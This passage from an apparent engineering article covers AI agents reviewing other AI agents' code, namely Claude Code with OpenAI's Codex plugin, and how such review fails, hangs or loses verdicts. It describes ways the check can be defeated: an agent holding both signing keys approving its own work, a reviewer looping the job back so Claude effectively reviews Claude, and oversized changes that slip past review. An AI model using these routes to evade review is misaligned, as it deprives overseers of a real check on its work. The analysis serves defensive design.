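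In a separate test on mathematics problems, MeshHeal isolated one degraded agent after eight tasks on average and the other after about 12. After recovering, the agents needed about 45 more tasks to return to normal use. A team that makes five changes a day would wait roughly two days for MeshHeal to isolate a degraded agent and, once the agent had recovered, nine days for it to return to normal use.

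Comparing agents with their peers worked better than a fixed cut-off. With one pair of models, a fixed cut-off isolated all four healthy agents, while MeshHeal's peer comparison isolated none of them and caught both degraded ones. However, the simulated failures were severe. In an audit of the scores, healthy agents' outputs averaged 0.89 and degraded agents' outputs 0.08. MeshHeal also caught both degraded agents when the replacement model was less weak, but a reviewer that becomes slightly less thorough would be much harder to detect.

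With only one implementing agent and one reviewer, there is no group of peers to compare. The shop could instead test its reviewer regularly on old changes with known defects. If the reviewer normally finds 12 of 20 defects and one day finds six, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard deviation is about 2.2. A fall to ten would be well within normal variation, so detecting a decline that small would take a larger set of defects.

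## Separate logins, processes and permissions

Even if the shop notices at once that its reviewer has failed, the implementing agent still has to finish the refund change. Isolating the agent from the reviewer's faults takes several boundaries, because each boundary stops only some faults. For example, a separate login doesn't protect the agent from a crash in the reviewer, and a separate process doesn't help if the agent waits forever for the reviewer's reply.

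### Killing the reviewer and freezing it

A team can test failure isolation by giving the implementing agent a task, killing the reviewer in the middle of a review, and checking whether the agent still finishes. The team then repeats the task but freezes the reviewer instead. (On macOS and Linux, `kill -STOP` pauses a process without ending it.) Freezing is the harder test because a dead process's connections usually close, which the caller can detect, while a frozen process keeps them open and sends nothing. The setup passes if the agent finishes both times without much delay, its code is intact, and the record shows that a review is missing.

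Passing the test doesn't mean that unreviewed code goes live. If the shop wants the finished refund change to wait for a verdict, it can block the merge until then, while the agent completes its edits and tests and moves on to other work.

Removing components one at a time also shows which of them a task depends on. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers plain-language questions from public data, such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. An orchestrator runs four agents in order. The first clarifies the question, the second finds a dataset, the third analyses it and the fourth writes the report. The researchers removed each agent in turn and left its work to the orchestrator, testing 50 questions with five models. A separate language model compared the resulting reports with those of the full system. The system often produced no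 meaningful output without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, but it usually still gave an answer without the clarifying or reporting agent, though with less detail or weaker logic.

The division is less clean than this suggests. Montazeri and colleagues report 243 to 280 complete failures, counted from the judge's explanations. But removing one agent affected at most 250 reports (50 × 5), so these can't be counts of failed tasks. With GPT-4o Mini, the full system beat the version without the analysis agent in only 42% of comparisons on factual consistency, so the version without it probably produced a real report much of the time. Grok 3 Mini gave no usable results without the reporting agent, although the other models could manage without it.

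Still, the experiment illustrates the difference between components whose output the task needs and components that only improve the result. A reviewer of finished work should be the second kind, since the code exists before the review starts. But even an optional component can stop the system if it hangs. PublicAgent can work without its clarifying agent, but it runs its agents in sequence, so a frozen clarifying agent would probably stop everything. A reviewer that hangs can also stop the work whenever the implementing agent has to wait for it.

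Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, describes a setting that marks a tool server as required, which stops the session if the server fails to start. A team that connects its reviewer to Codex as a tool server should leave this option off. Even with the option off, as of June 2026 Codex did not regularly check whether a connected server was still working, and detected a failure only when a call failed.

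### Logins and identities

If the reviewer has its own account, an expired login or a used-up quota on that account stops only the reviews. On a shared account, a few long reviews could use up the quota that the implementing agent needs for the refund code. Giving each agent its own key may not prevent this, because keys on one account can share a quota. Using a reviewer from another company avoids the problem, but Vaughan (2026) points out in *codex-plugin-cc: OpenAI Ships Codex Inside Claude Code* that each team then has two accounts to manage and usage limits split across two providers.

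Separate logins can also record the author and reviewer as different identities. Swink AgentShore's *Claude doesn't grade Claude* describes a system for coordinating coding agents in which the author and reviewer use different GitHub keys, so the project's history shows two signers. The software blocks a review if the two identities match, and even a person can't override the rule. If no suitable reviewer is available, the scheduler gives the agents other work or starts a new reviewer, so a missing reviewer doesn't leave the whole system idle.

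Swink AgentShore presents the reviewer's signature as a structural barrier to automatic approval, which overstates what a signature proves. It shows which account approved the change, but not how carefully the reviewer checked it. The signature is also weak evidence of a separate review if the implementing agent can read the reviewer's key. If both keys are in the same folder on a developer's laptop, an agent with access to that folder could approve its own work.

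### Processes

An operating system gives each process its own memory. If the reviewer runs in a separate process and crashes, the implementing agent's process keeps running. The separation also limits the damage from some memory faults, but a reviewer that uses up the machine's memory can still cause the operating system to end other processes, including the implementing agent's, unless the team caps the reviewer's memory use.

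The caller also needs its own time limit for each review, because a timer inside the reviewer's process stops if that process freezes. The implementing agent, or the harness around it, should run the timer and carry on when the time runs out.

### Read-only access and a fixed copy

Read-only access stops the reviewer from altering the work. In the contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex broke some of Claude's correct solutions because it could return a rewritten program. A read-only reviewer could have broken them only by recommending edits that Claude then made.

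Giving the reviewer read-only access doesn't stop the implementing agent from changing the files during the review. The reviewer might read a refund function before an edit and its tests afterward, then report a mismatch that no finished version contained. Reviewing a fixed copy, such as a saved version of the code in a separate folder, is safer because the verdict then applies to a version the team can identify.

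Reviewers benefit from running code, but tests often create temporary files, which read-only access blocks. A disposable copy also solves this problem, because the reviewer can write whatever the tests require without touching the implementing agent's files. The copy should not contain the live bank credentials, though, because a test could use them to send a real refund, causing harm outside the copy.

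### Time and spending limits

Even if each review has a time limit, many reviews can add up to a long delay. If the refund task includes 20 reviews and each runs into a ten-minute limit, the agent waits 200 minutes. The shop could also limit the total wait to, say, 30 minutes per task. After that, the agent stops waiting, and any later reviews run in the background.

Spending works the same way. Suppose both agents share a $40 budget, the implementing agent needs $15 and each review costs $3. If they disagree for ten rounds, the reviews cost $30, which leaves the implementing agent $10, too little to finish. A $15 cap on total review spending allows at most five reviews and leaves at least $25 for the work.

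Separate accounts only partly replace a limit on the number of review rounds. In a long disagreement, the implementing agent also uses its own quota to answer findings and edit code, so the loop can use up the quotas of both accounts. A round limit controls usage on both.

### How OpenAI's Codex plugin works

OpenAI released its plugin for Claude Code at the end of March 2026. A developer who is working with Claude can type `/codex:review` and get a review from Codex without leaving the session. The plugin doesn't install a second copy of Codex, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* notes. It uses the installation, settings and login already on the machine. Vaughan (2026), in *codex-plugin-cc: OpenAI's Official Cross-Provider Bridge for Claude Code*, describes the parts that handle a review:

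1. Claude Code runs a small local program, the companion, which works out what to review. By default, it takes the changes that the developer has not yet committed to the project's history. If there are none, it compares the current branch with the main one.
2. The companion sends the request to a second local program, the broker, which holds a single connection to Codex.
3. The broker passes the request to the Codex app server, a form of Codex that other programs can control. Codex reads the code and runs the review under the developer's Codex login.
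4. The app server reports progress as it goes. When the review ends, it sends a final message, `turn/completed`, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*.
5. The companion shows the findings and saves them in a file for that job.

oldeucryptoboi, in *OpenAI Just Shipped a Plugin So Codex Runs Inside Claude Code*, found the same chain in the plugin's code and summed it up as "Fire, wait, print."

The broker handles one active request at a time. If a second arrives, the broker immediately returns a "busy" error code. This is better than silence because the implementing agent can continue working and ask again later, but the code still counts as a missing verdict. The broker accepts cancel requests even while busy, because otherwise nobody could stop a stuck review. Vaughan also describes extra background jobs as waiting in a queue, but in both descriptions only one job runs at a time.

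A review can run in the foreground, where the session waits for it, or in the background. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex plugin for Claude Code* generally recommends the background, especially for changes to several files. For a background review, the plugin starts a detached worker, a process that keeps running after the command that launched it has returned, so Claude can continue editing. The developer uses `/codex:status` to check on the job, `/codex:result` to read the findings and `/codex:cancel` to stop it.

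These commands work because the plugin saves each job's state to disk. A job starts as queued, then becomes running, and ends as successful, failed or cancelled. Its file also holds the exit code and the output, and a separate log records what happened and when. A finished review doesn't disappear if the conversation moves on. But the worker is detached only from the command that started it, not from the Claude Code session. When the session ends, the plugin shuts down the broker and kills any jobs still running, so a developer who closes the session before a review finishes loses that review.

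The plugin has several of the boundaries a team would want. Codex has its own account and processes, and its reviews are read-only. But the reviewer uses the same login and quota as the developer's other work in Codex, so a long Codex session in the morning could leave no quota for reviews in the afternoon.

The reviewer, Codex, also reads the same checkout (working copy of the code) that Claude is editing. For a small change, the plugin includes the full text of the change in its request, which gives Codex something close to a fixed copy. For a larger change, where a stable copy matters most, the plugin sends only a summary and Codex reads the files itself. If the review runs in the background, Claude may be editing those files at the same time.

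### Where the plugin's isolation leaked

The plugin's users soon found that reviews could disappear or hang. The GitHub user moabualruz (2026), in the pull request *fix: unblock /codex:rescue and long /codex:review runs*, traced one of these failures to Claude Code's time limit for shell commands. Claude Code ran foreground reviews as shell commands, which it stops after 120 seconds by default. Reviews of substantial changes took three to ten minutes, and a review of a change with 44 files and 827 added lines took about five and a half. Claude Code therefore ended the command before Codex had finished, and the job's file continued to show the job as running.

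A second user reproduced the fault on a change of 22 files. No output reached the conversation, so the review appeared to hang. With the proposed fix, the same review finished in under three minutes and reported real problems. The time limit returned control to Claude, but it also discarded useful reviews, mostly on larger changes. The fix raises the limit to ten minutes, the maximum that Claude Code allows. Since some reviews take about that long, running them in the background is still safer.

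A lost connection caused a worse fault. jonny981 (2026), in *fix(runtime): prevent tracked jobs hanging forever on broker disconnect*, had asked Codex to review about 4,500 lines of documents. After a few minutes the worker went silent. The status command reported the job as running for more than nine minutes without progress, and an attempt to cancel it failed because the broker had died. So had the companion. Four separate weaknesses combined to produce this:

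- The companion waited for the message that ends a review, but did not watch for the connection closing. If Codex died first, the message never came.
- The job had no overall time limit.
- The broker could outlive the Codex process and continue accepting requests that it had no way to serve.
- The status command repeated the saved record without checking whether the process still existed.

jonny981 proposed a remedy for each. The companion would stop waiting when the connection closed, and any job would fail after 30 minutes. The broker would shut down when Codex died, so that the next request could start a new one. The status command would ask the operating system whether the process was alive and, if not, mark the job as failed. Codex reviewed this pull request, which jonny981 had written with Claude Code, and found a mistake in the last remedy. If eight or more newer jobs had finished,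 a job that the command had just marked as failed could drop off the displayed list, so the developer would never learn of the failure.

Another project, which connects Claude Code to the coding agent OpenCode, adopted the time limit and the process check within days. Two processes could read the same file of saved job records and overwrite each other's changes. Checking for dead jobs on every status request made this more likely, so the developers added a lock that lets only one process update the file at a time. They also added an option to give delegated coding tasks their own copy of the code on a separate branch, which the user can keep or discard.

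A connection can also stay open while nothing arrives. OJamals (2026), in *feat(codex): per-turn watchdog with TurnWatchdogError + exit 124*, found that the companion would then wait forever, and proposed a watchdog timer that restarts whenever Codex sends a progress message. If the timer is set to ten minutes, an eight-minute review that reports every 30 seconds runs to the end, but a review that sends no progress message for ten minutes ends with a distinct error code, so the calling program can tell it apart from a clean review.

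A watchdog and an overall limit catch different faults. A reviewer that keeps sending progress messages without reaching a verdict would never trigger the watchdog, but the 30-minute limit would stop it. If a reviewer goes silent after four minutes, the watchdog would stop it at minute 14, whereas the overall limit alone would let it hold up the job until minute 30.

The proposed watchdog is off unless the user sets it. Codex's automated review of the code found two gaps. The setting did not apply to the ordinary `/codex:review` command, although stalled runs of that command had prompted the proposal. Also, if the request to start a review stalled, the timer would expire without releasing the companion. Freezing Codex at several points, including before the review begins, would have exposed both gaps.

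Even the channel between two processes can fail. A pipe, which carries one program's output to another, holds a limited amount of data, and when it is full the sender has to wait for the receiver to read some. Vaughan (2026) describes a case on Windows in which Codex ran commands with a lot of output, filled the pipe to the broker and hung the review session, although neither program had crashed.

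OpenAI fixed some early faults quickly. The notes for version 1.0.2 list a fix for a Windows error that prevented the Codex app server from starting. Version 1.0.4 changed `/codex:rescue`, which hands a whole task to Codex. According to moabualruz, the command's instructions had told one of Claude Code's subagents to start another, which Claude Code doesn't allow, so the request never reached Codex. The notes for 1.0.4 don't list any of the three proposals about hanging or interrupted reviews.

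| Fault | Proposed remedy | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `/codex:rescue` never reaches Codex | Start the subagent in a way Claude Code allows | Fixed in version 1.0.4 |
| Foreground reviews end after 120 seconds | Raise the limit to ten minutes | Proposal still open on 5 May |
| Jobs hang after a lost connection | Watch the connection, check the process, stop after 30 minutes | Proposal still open in mid-April |
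| Silent reviews never end | Optional watchdog | Proposal still open on 21 May |

OJamals worked from version 1.0.4 and found on 10 May that a silent review could still hang forever, so that version evidently lacked the 30-minute limit too. Later releases may have fixed any of these faults. A team can test for the hangs in a few minutes by killing and freezing Codex during a trial review.

### A reviewer that handed the review back

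The software company Sendbird makes a plugin that lets Codex users send work to Claude Code, the reverse of what OpenAI's plugin does. When some developers installed both, reviews looped between the two agents. Claude Code would request a review, and OpenAI's plugin would start Codex with the developer's ordinary settings, which included Sendbird's plugin and its instructions for getting a review from Claude Code. Codex followed those instructions and sent the job back to Claude Code, whose work it was supposed to review.

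According to Sendbird's notes for version 1.4.2, the work then looped between the two assistants, Codex spent minutes in its waiting tool, and the developer received an account of the process instead of findings. Separate accounts and processes could not prevent this, because the fault came through the shared settings. It would arguably have been worse if the loop had ended with a verdict, because Claude would have reviewed Claude's code and the review would have been recorded as Codex's.

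Claude Code sets certain environment variables, which are values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. With Sendbird's fix, if the plugin finds these variables when a Codex session begins, it labels the session as coming from Claude Code. It then refuses to delegate reviews or tasks from that session and tells Codex to do the work itself. The same release stopped the plugin's end-of-turn check from running a full Claude review in sessions where no user had typed anything.

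The check allows delegation in interactive sessions and in any session without a label because, Sendbird reasons, the loop can't occur there. But the protection depends on the variables reaching the plugin, so a wrapper script that clears them could bring the loop back. A more general solution is to start the reviewer with its own settings, containing a login and only the tools a review requires, so that it has no tool for delegating the review.

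### What the two agents still share

With the plugin, both agents still run on one machine, use one network connection and read one copy of the repository. If the laptop sleeps or the network fails, both stop, but the reviewer adds little delay, as in a shared outage. The reviewer does more harm when it uses up something the implementing agent needs. If the reviewer's tests fill the disk, for instance, an implementing agent that was working normally can no longer save its edits. Limiting the reviewer's disk space and memory is therefore more urgent than adding a second network connection.

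The shop could move the reviewer to a server, where it would review pull requests instead of files on the laptop. The two agents would no longer compete for memory or disk space, but the reviewer would depend on GitHub to fetch the code and deliver its findings. The two AI companies may also rent computers from the same cloud provider, so a single outage there could stop both agents. Customers can't easily find out whether the companies share a provider, but they can compare the dates of the companies' past outage notices.

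Both agents also usually have the same human owner. One developer at the shop may renew both logins, pay both bills and answer both agents' questions. If the reviewer's login expires while that developer is on holiday, the implementing agent can keep working if the two are well isolated, but reviews stop until somebody else can log in.

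## Fallback for finished work: proceed, wait or hand over

Isolation lets the implementing agent finish the refund change when its reviewer fails, but the shop still has to decide what to do with a finished change that has no verdict. A merge rule fails open if it lets such a change proceed and fails closed if it holds the change. The two rules differ only when the verdict is missing, so if the reviewer has reported a double refund, a gate should hold the change under either rule.

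### The case for failing open

People who favour failing open usually treat AI review as an extra. Garry Tan's gstack, a collection of prepared instructions for Claude Code, took this position in March 2026, when it began running Codex reviews automatically before a change ships. The instructions in *feat: default codex reviews in /ship and /review* (2026) let work continue after an expired login, a five-minute timeout or an empty response, because Codex is "a quality enhancement, not a prerequisite". That is reasonable if a person also reads the code, but harder to defend if the AI review is the only one, as it was for most of the reviewed pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined.

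Another premise is that reviewers often fail. At one project, about 25% of recent review requests ran into a used-up Codex quota, according to rig-docs' *feat(codex-cli): fail-fast gate at process() entry* (2026). At dotCMS, which makes content management software, about 43% of recent automatic reviews by GPT-5.5 produced no output. The developer sfreudenthaler (2026), in *fix(codex-executor): handle response.incomplete + raise output-token budget*, traced this to a limit of 2,048 tokens that covered both the model's reasoning and its answer. The model sometimes reached the limit before it began writing the review. A gate that failed closed would have held back the changes awaiting those reviews. But raising the limit removed the main cause, so a failure rate like this is at least as good a reason to repair the reviewer as to proceed without it.

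The last premise is that delay does more harm than a slightly worse result. A3E Ecosystem, which builds AI trading and content systems, makes this argument in *Fail-Open LLM Architecture* for systems in which one model makes a decision and another reviews it. If the system returns nothing whenever the reviewer fails, the team loses the first model's work. A3E Ecosystem therefore passes the first model's decision through with a warning. Its examples include trading signals and draft replies to customers, which lose their value quickly. A finished code change usually keeps its value for a few hours, so the premise is weaker there.

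A3E Ecosystem makes exceptions for moving money and for regulated output such as medical advice. The refund code is plainly one of these exceptions. Trading signals are a less clear case. The company lets them through unreviewed, although somebody may trade on them.

### The case for failing closed

The main argument for failing closed is that reviewers fail more often at risky times or on risky changes, when the team most needs the check. This is plausible. For example, quotas run out on the busiest days, when people also have the least time to read code.

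Failing closed also makes permanent faults visible. In 2026, Codex began to reject a combination of arguments that gstack's review commands used, so every one of those reviews failed with an error before the model read any code. If a team lets changes through after any error, a fault like this leaves every change unreviewed until somebody notices. A gate that fails closed would reveal the fault by blocking the first merge.

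A failure can take a while to notice. In *fix(codex): surface non-zero exits so wrappers stop reading as silent stalls*, genisis0x (2026) found that gstack's `/codex` command recognised timeouts but hid most other errors. The implementing agent saw an empty reply, assumed the model had stalled, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on the wrong diagnosis. One user had this problem about five times in a week.

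A rule that fails open also lets an author in a hurry bypass review, deliberately or not, by submitting a change too large for the reviewer to finish in time.

The main objection is that people find ways around a gate that holds up too much work. OpenAI, writing about its own code reviewer, warns that users will bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. If the shop's gate blocks merges every time a login expires, its developers will probably learn to override it without checking why it blocked them, and they may do so when it blocks a real defect.

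### Unreviewed changes are not a random sample

A low rate of missing verdicts can hide a much higher rate among defective changes. Suppose the shop makes 100 changes, and its reviewer times out on 1% of small changes and 20% of large ones:

| | Small changes | Large changes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| With a defect | 4 (5%) | 6 (30%) | 10 |
| Without a verdict | 0.8 (1%) | 4 (20%) | 4.8 |
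| With a defect and no verdict | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.24 |

Only 4.8% of the changes lack a verdict, but they include 12.4% of the defective ones. The chance that an unreviewed change has a defect is

P(defect | no verdict) = 1.24 / 4.8 ≈ 26%,

compared with 10% for all changes. A3E Ecosystem recommends tracking the share of decisions that pass without review and treats anything above 5% as a warning sign. The shop would be just under that threshold.

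The size of a change may be a poor guide to whether its review will fail. At dotCMS, a change of 137 lines got no review while one of 208 lines did, and sfreudenthaler concluded that failures depended on how much the model reasoned, not on the length of the change. If code that takes more reasoning to review is also more likely to contain defects, the unreviewed changes will still be the riskier ones, but a team won't see this by sorting its missing reviews by line count.

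The cause of a missing verdict therefore matters. An expired login stops reviews of easy and difficult changes alike, so it isn't evidence about the code. A timeout is weak evidence that the change is difficult, but it isn't evidence of a particular defect. Similarly, when an approval review times out, Codex tells its agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe (OpenAI's *Auto-review*).

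### Holding the change while the agent works

Failing closed doesn't have to stop the implementing agent. The finished refund change can wait unmerged in a queue while the agent starts another task.

The optional review gate in OpenAI's Codex plugin makes the agent wait instead. According to Vaughan, a hook starts a Codex review when Claude is about to finish, and Claude waits up to 15 minutes for the result. The gate treats a timeout or a failed review as a refusal. The plugin's documentation warns that the gate can use up a quota quickly if nobody supervises it.

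With this design, an expired Codex login can trap Claude in a loop. The gate blocks Claude from finishing but gives it no finding to fix, so Claude tries again and is blocked again. By default, Claude Code lets the turn end after eight blocks in a row, according to *claude code stop hook cap*. If all eight reviews timed out, Claude would lose two hours and the turn would end without a verdict. A rule on the merge button would instead hold the refund change for as long as necessary and leave Claude free to work.

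OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one API, publishes a design that avoids the wait. In OpenRouter's *Automatic Code Review*, the hook at the end of Claude's turn runs only a quick check, which takes less than a second:

1. The check looks for uncommitted changes and compares a summary of them with the one it saved last time.
2. If the summary has changed, the hook passes it to Claude with instructions for starting a review.
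3. Claude decides whether the changes are substantial enough. If so, it starts Codex as a background task.
4. The developer and Claude carry on working. When Codex finishes, Claude reads the findings and reports them.

OpenRouter gives three reasons for not running the whole review inside the hook: it would block Claude for minutes, it would run even after answers that changed no code, and nothing would prevent a duplicate review.

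The published code handles failed reviews less well. It saves the summary before the review starts, so if Codex then crashes, the next check finds no change and does not request another review. Saving the summary only after a successful review would fix this. The summary lists only files and line counts, so the check also misses any edit that leaves those unchanged. If Codex fails partway through its answer, the program prints the partial answer as the review and exits normally. Claude also decides whether its own work needs a review, which the shop should not allow for payment code. These gaps matter less for an advisory review than for a gate.

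### When a queue stops working

Queuing works less well if later work depends on the change. Suppose the agent builds refund emails, a refund report and a customer page on top of the unmerged refund code, spending two hours on each. If there is a 10% chance that the review will force a redesign and ruin all three, the expected loss is 0.6 hours of work. Continuing is better than leaving the agent idle for an afternoon, but the expected loss grows with each dependent change. The shop could allow two or three dependent changes and then give the agent unrelated work.

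A queue can also grow faster than it clears. If the shop's agents finish λ changes an hour, the reviewer can handle μ, and an outage lasts T hours, the time needed to clear the backlog after the outage is

λT / (μ − λ).

If ten changes arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle 12, a four-hour outage creates a backlog of 40 changes. This takes 20 hours to clear, because the reviewer handles only two more changes an hour than arrive. If it can handle only ten an hour, the backlog never clears. Asking people to take over won't help much at this scale, since an engineer who reviews two changes an hour would need 20 hours for the 40, even if no new ones arrived.

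Letting low-stakes changes through unreviewed shortens the wait for changes that must be reviewed, such as those to payments. If six of the ten changes each hour are help pages and similar low-stakes work, only 16 changes pile up. The reviewer clears them in two hours, as long as the shop keeps letting low-stakes changes through until then.

### How long a change should wait

The shop can choose between proceeding and waiting by comparing costs. It should proceed without the review when

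p × r × f × L < w × t.

The left side is the expected loss that the review would prevent, as in the net-benefit condition, and p is the chance of a defect. On the right, w is the loss from each hour of delay and t is the expected number of hours until a verdict. Dividing the left side by w gives the longest wait worth accepting.

The expected benefits in the table come from the earlier example, and the delay costs are invented. The refund feature saves staff from processing partial refunds by hand, and the help-page correction prevents a few calls from confused customers. The last column shows a different payment change, an urgent fix for a fault that is already costing the shop money.

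| | Refund feature | Help-page correction | Urgent payment fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss the review would prevent | $450 | $9 | $450 |
| Cost of each hour's delay | $20 | $10 | $600 |
| Longest wait worth accepting | 22.5 hours | 54 minutes | 45 minutes |

The refund feature should wait through most outages. A3E Ecosystem cites TU Delft research that found median recovery times of 0.77 to 1.23 hours for incidents at the major AI providers. The company warns that a system that fails open will therefore run unreviewed for hours each month. A team that holds its changes would typically wait about an hour, which costs the refund feature around $20. For the help page, an hour is roughly the break-even point.

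Sometimes the team knows exactly how long it will wait. When Codex refuses a request because the quota has run out, its reply includes the reset time. In the project that rig-docs describes, that was up to about four hours away. At the rates above, waiting four hours costs $80 for the refund feature and $40 for the help page, and only the refund feature should wait. The project's system recorded the reset time but did not check it before starting a review, so each attempt called Codex again, got the same refusal and waited about 13 seconds. After three attempts, the system reported the agent as stuck. The fix was to check the reset time first and skip the call if that time had not passed.

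The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of waiting because it omits the cost of the review and its false alarms. Subtracting those costs, as in the earlier example, shortens the longest justified wait for the refund feature to about 18 hours. The help page should not be delayed at all, because reviewing it costs more than it saves.

Failing closed for all payment code would be too crude. The table assumes the same risk of a defect for both payment changes, but waiting costs 30 times as much for the urgent fix. Somebody wrote that fix in a hurry, so p may be higher than the table assumes, and an engineer should at least read it.

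A timeout raises p for the reason given above. If it doubles the chance of a defect in the refund feature to 40%, the longest wait doubles to 45 hours. But waiting may not help, because the same change will probably time out again. The shop would do better to split the change into smaller parts or give it to an engineer.

Proceeding also doesn't rule out a later review. If the shop publishes the help page now and reviews it once the service recovers, a defect does harm only until then, and reverting the page is easy. The shop can't take back a duplicate refund, but it could merge the refund code with the feature switched off, so that dependent work can continue, and switch the feature on after the review.

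Nobody will estimate these quantities for every change, so a team needs a rough substitute. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet security and content delivery company Cloudflare, describes a system that sorts changes by size and file path. A change of up to ten lines normally gets two agents, and a large one gets at least seven. Any change to files that look security-sensitive, such as login or encryption code, gets the full set, even if it alters one line. Cloudflare uses the tiers to save money, and the average cost is $0.20 for the smallest tier and $1.68 for the largest. The shop could use similar tiers to choose a fallback, so that when a verdict is missing, changes to the payment folder wait and changes to help pages proceed.

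### Backup models at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's system also shows how to prevent some missing verdicts. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026 it completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), a volume at which rate limits and outages are routine. It can block a merge when it finds a critical problem.

Each model has a circuit breaker, which stops calls to that model after repeated failures. The system then switches to a backup, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 or from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5. After two minutes, it sends the original model one trial request to see whether it has recovered. Without a breaker, every review during an outage would wait for its own timeout and keep sending requests to a service that was already failing.

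A backup from the same model family probably reviews similarly, but it depends on the same provider. For a wider outage, Cloudflare's staff can switch off a whole provider in a central settings service, and running reviews move to other providers within five seconds.

The system uses a backup model only for faults that another model might avoid, such as rate limits and overloaded servers. It doesn't try one after a login error, on the assumption that the backup would have the same bad credentials. That holds only for models that share a login, so a backup from another company could still help. The system also doesn't try a backup when a review exceeds the model's context limit (the amount of text it can take in), on the grounds that the backup has the same limit. Very large changes therefore have no fallback, although by the argument about selection they need one most.

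Time limits keep the fallbacks from adding up to a long wait. Most reviewers get five minutes, and the code quality reviewer gets ten. All the reviewers together get 25 minutes, and the system does not retry if less than two minutes remain. It also ends any session that produces no output in its first minute. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and 99% finished within 10 minutes 21 seconds.

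Some verdicts were missing because engineers cancelled reviews that they thought were stuck. This happened often, because large models can think for a long time without producing output. Cloudflare almost eliminated these cancellations by printing a line every 30 seconds to say that the model was still thinking.

If the gate still blocks an urgent change, a human reviewer can comment "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the AI found. Engineers did this on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. The low number suggests that the gate rarely delayed urgent work, though the system is also lenient by design and doesn't block a merge over a single warning. It doesn't show how many defects the gate stopped. Because the system records each override, Cloudflare can check afterwards what those 288 changes did.

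### A ladder of fallbacks

Between an ordinary review and an indefinite wait, a team has several other options:

| Fallback | Where it helps | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Brief network faults, unreadable output | A few minutes |
| Backup reviewer | One model or provider is down | Some recall if the backup is weaker, and the effort of maintaining another model or account |
| Fresh-context review by the implementing agent's model | The other company is down | Errors that only the other model would find |
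| Tests only | No reviewer is available and the stakes are low | Protection against anything the tests leave out |
| Review by a person | The stakes are high | An engineer's time |
| Hold | Nobody suitable is free | Time, and possibly dependent work |

A team does not need to try every step in order. If the reviewer's login has expired, a retry is pointless, but a fresh-context review can start at once because it uses the implementing agent's login. If the review of a very large change times out, the retry, the backup reviewer and the fresh-context review may all fail the same way, so the change should go straight to a person or back to the implementing agent to be split.

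The fresh-context review may catch more errors than one would expect. In the first run of Song's experiment, Claude in a new session found only eight fewer of the 150 planted errors than GPT-5.4. The gap may be wider for mistakes that a model makes unintentionally.

Tests should run whether or not a reviewer is available, so "tests only" means proceeding without a review. For the refund feature, this fallback would let the double payment through.

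Handing the change to a person is often better than proceeding or waiting. Suppose the reviewer's login expires while the developer who can renew it is away for a week. Proceeding with the refund feature has an expected loss of $450, and waiting 168 hours costs $3,360. An engineer who reads the change for an hour might cost $100. If the engineer is as likely as the AI reviewer to find a defect, handing over is the best choice whenever the expected wait is longer than five hours. For the help page, proceeding has an expected loss of only $9, and the engineer's time would cost more than that after about five minutes.

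The engineer needs to know why they have been given the change. A message such as "Codex timed out after ten minutes and has not read this change" makes it clear that a full review is needed. An engineer who sees only a request for approval could easily assume that the AI reviewer has already checked the code.

### Recording "not reviewed"

If a log allows only pass and fail, a missing verdict must be recorded as one of them or left out. Recording it as a pass is the most dangerous option, because the dashboard then shows a check that never happened. The March version of gstack fixed this by checking for errors before writing to its log and adding an entry only when Codex returned some output. The entry included an identifier for the version of the code, so a later edit would make it visibly out of date.

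Two gaps remained. Any output counted as a review, so a partial answer could still lead to a log entry. If there was no entry, nobody could tell from the log whether the review had failed or the developer had never asked for one.

gstack's separate `/codex` command follows a much stricter rule in a later version, which Public Agent Wiki's *codex skill (gstack) (part 2)* reproduces. The gate works through five checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

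1. If Codex timed out or ended with an error, the result is a fail.
2. If the output is empty, the result is a fail.
3. If the output contains a finding in either of the two highest severity classes, the result is a fail.
4. If the output contains no severity labels at all, the result is a fail, and a person has to read it.
5. If the output contains only less serious findings, the result is a pass.

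The fourth check prevents the gate from passing a change just because it found no label for a serious defect. But it also requires a person to step in when a review finds nothing and says so in ordinary words. Reviewers often have nothing to report, so a rule like this could send many sound changes to people who are already short of time. Requiring the reviewer to end with a fixed line such as "no findings" would let the gate recognise a clean review.

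This version logs a missing verdict as "fail", with the status "issues_found" and zero findings. A careful reader could infer from the zero that no review took place, but a program that reads only the status would report problems that nobody has found. An implementing agent might then start looking for them in the refund code.

The same instructions show that a careless repair can turn a missing verdict into a misleading one. To get around the rejected arguments, gstack's developers had removed the option that tells Codex which changes to review and put that information in the prompt instead. The stricter version forbids this. At least in a later release, Codex ignored the request and reviewed whatever the developer had not yet committed. It produced a confident review of the wrong changes, which is worse than an error because it looks like a verdict. Recording which version was reviewed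 helps only if that information comes from the reviewer's actual input, not from the request.

dotCMS came closer to a proper third state. After the repair that sfreudenthaler proposed, the next release gave each review comment one of four headings: a normal review, a truncated one, no output, or cancelled. If no review appears, the job shows a red cross but doesn't block the merge. The system still fails open, but everyone can see that it has. Codex could not review the repair itself, because the account had reached its usage limit. The pull request shows this in a comment, and sfreudenthaler merged it within minutes.

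The record should list the result of the review separately from the decision about the change. For the refund feature, it might read "not reviewed: login expired; held for the payments engineer", and for the help page "not reviewed: login expired; merged, review due when service returns". It should also name the reviewer, so that nobody later mistakes a fresh-context review by Claude for one by Codex. The shop can then review the skipped changes once the login works again. It can also compare how often reviewed and unreviewed changes later need fixing, to see whether the changes that miss review tend to be the riskier ones.

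## Refusing an action without stopping the agent

A verdict on an action is useful only before the action runs, whereas finished code can wait in a queue for review. In the first section's example, the shop's agent asks to delete a table from the live payments database. Suppose it meant to clear its test data but named the wrong database.

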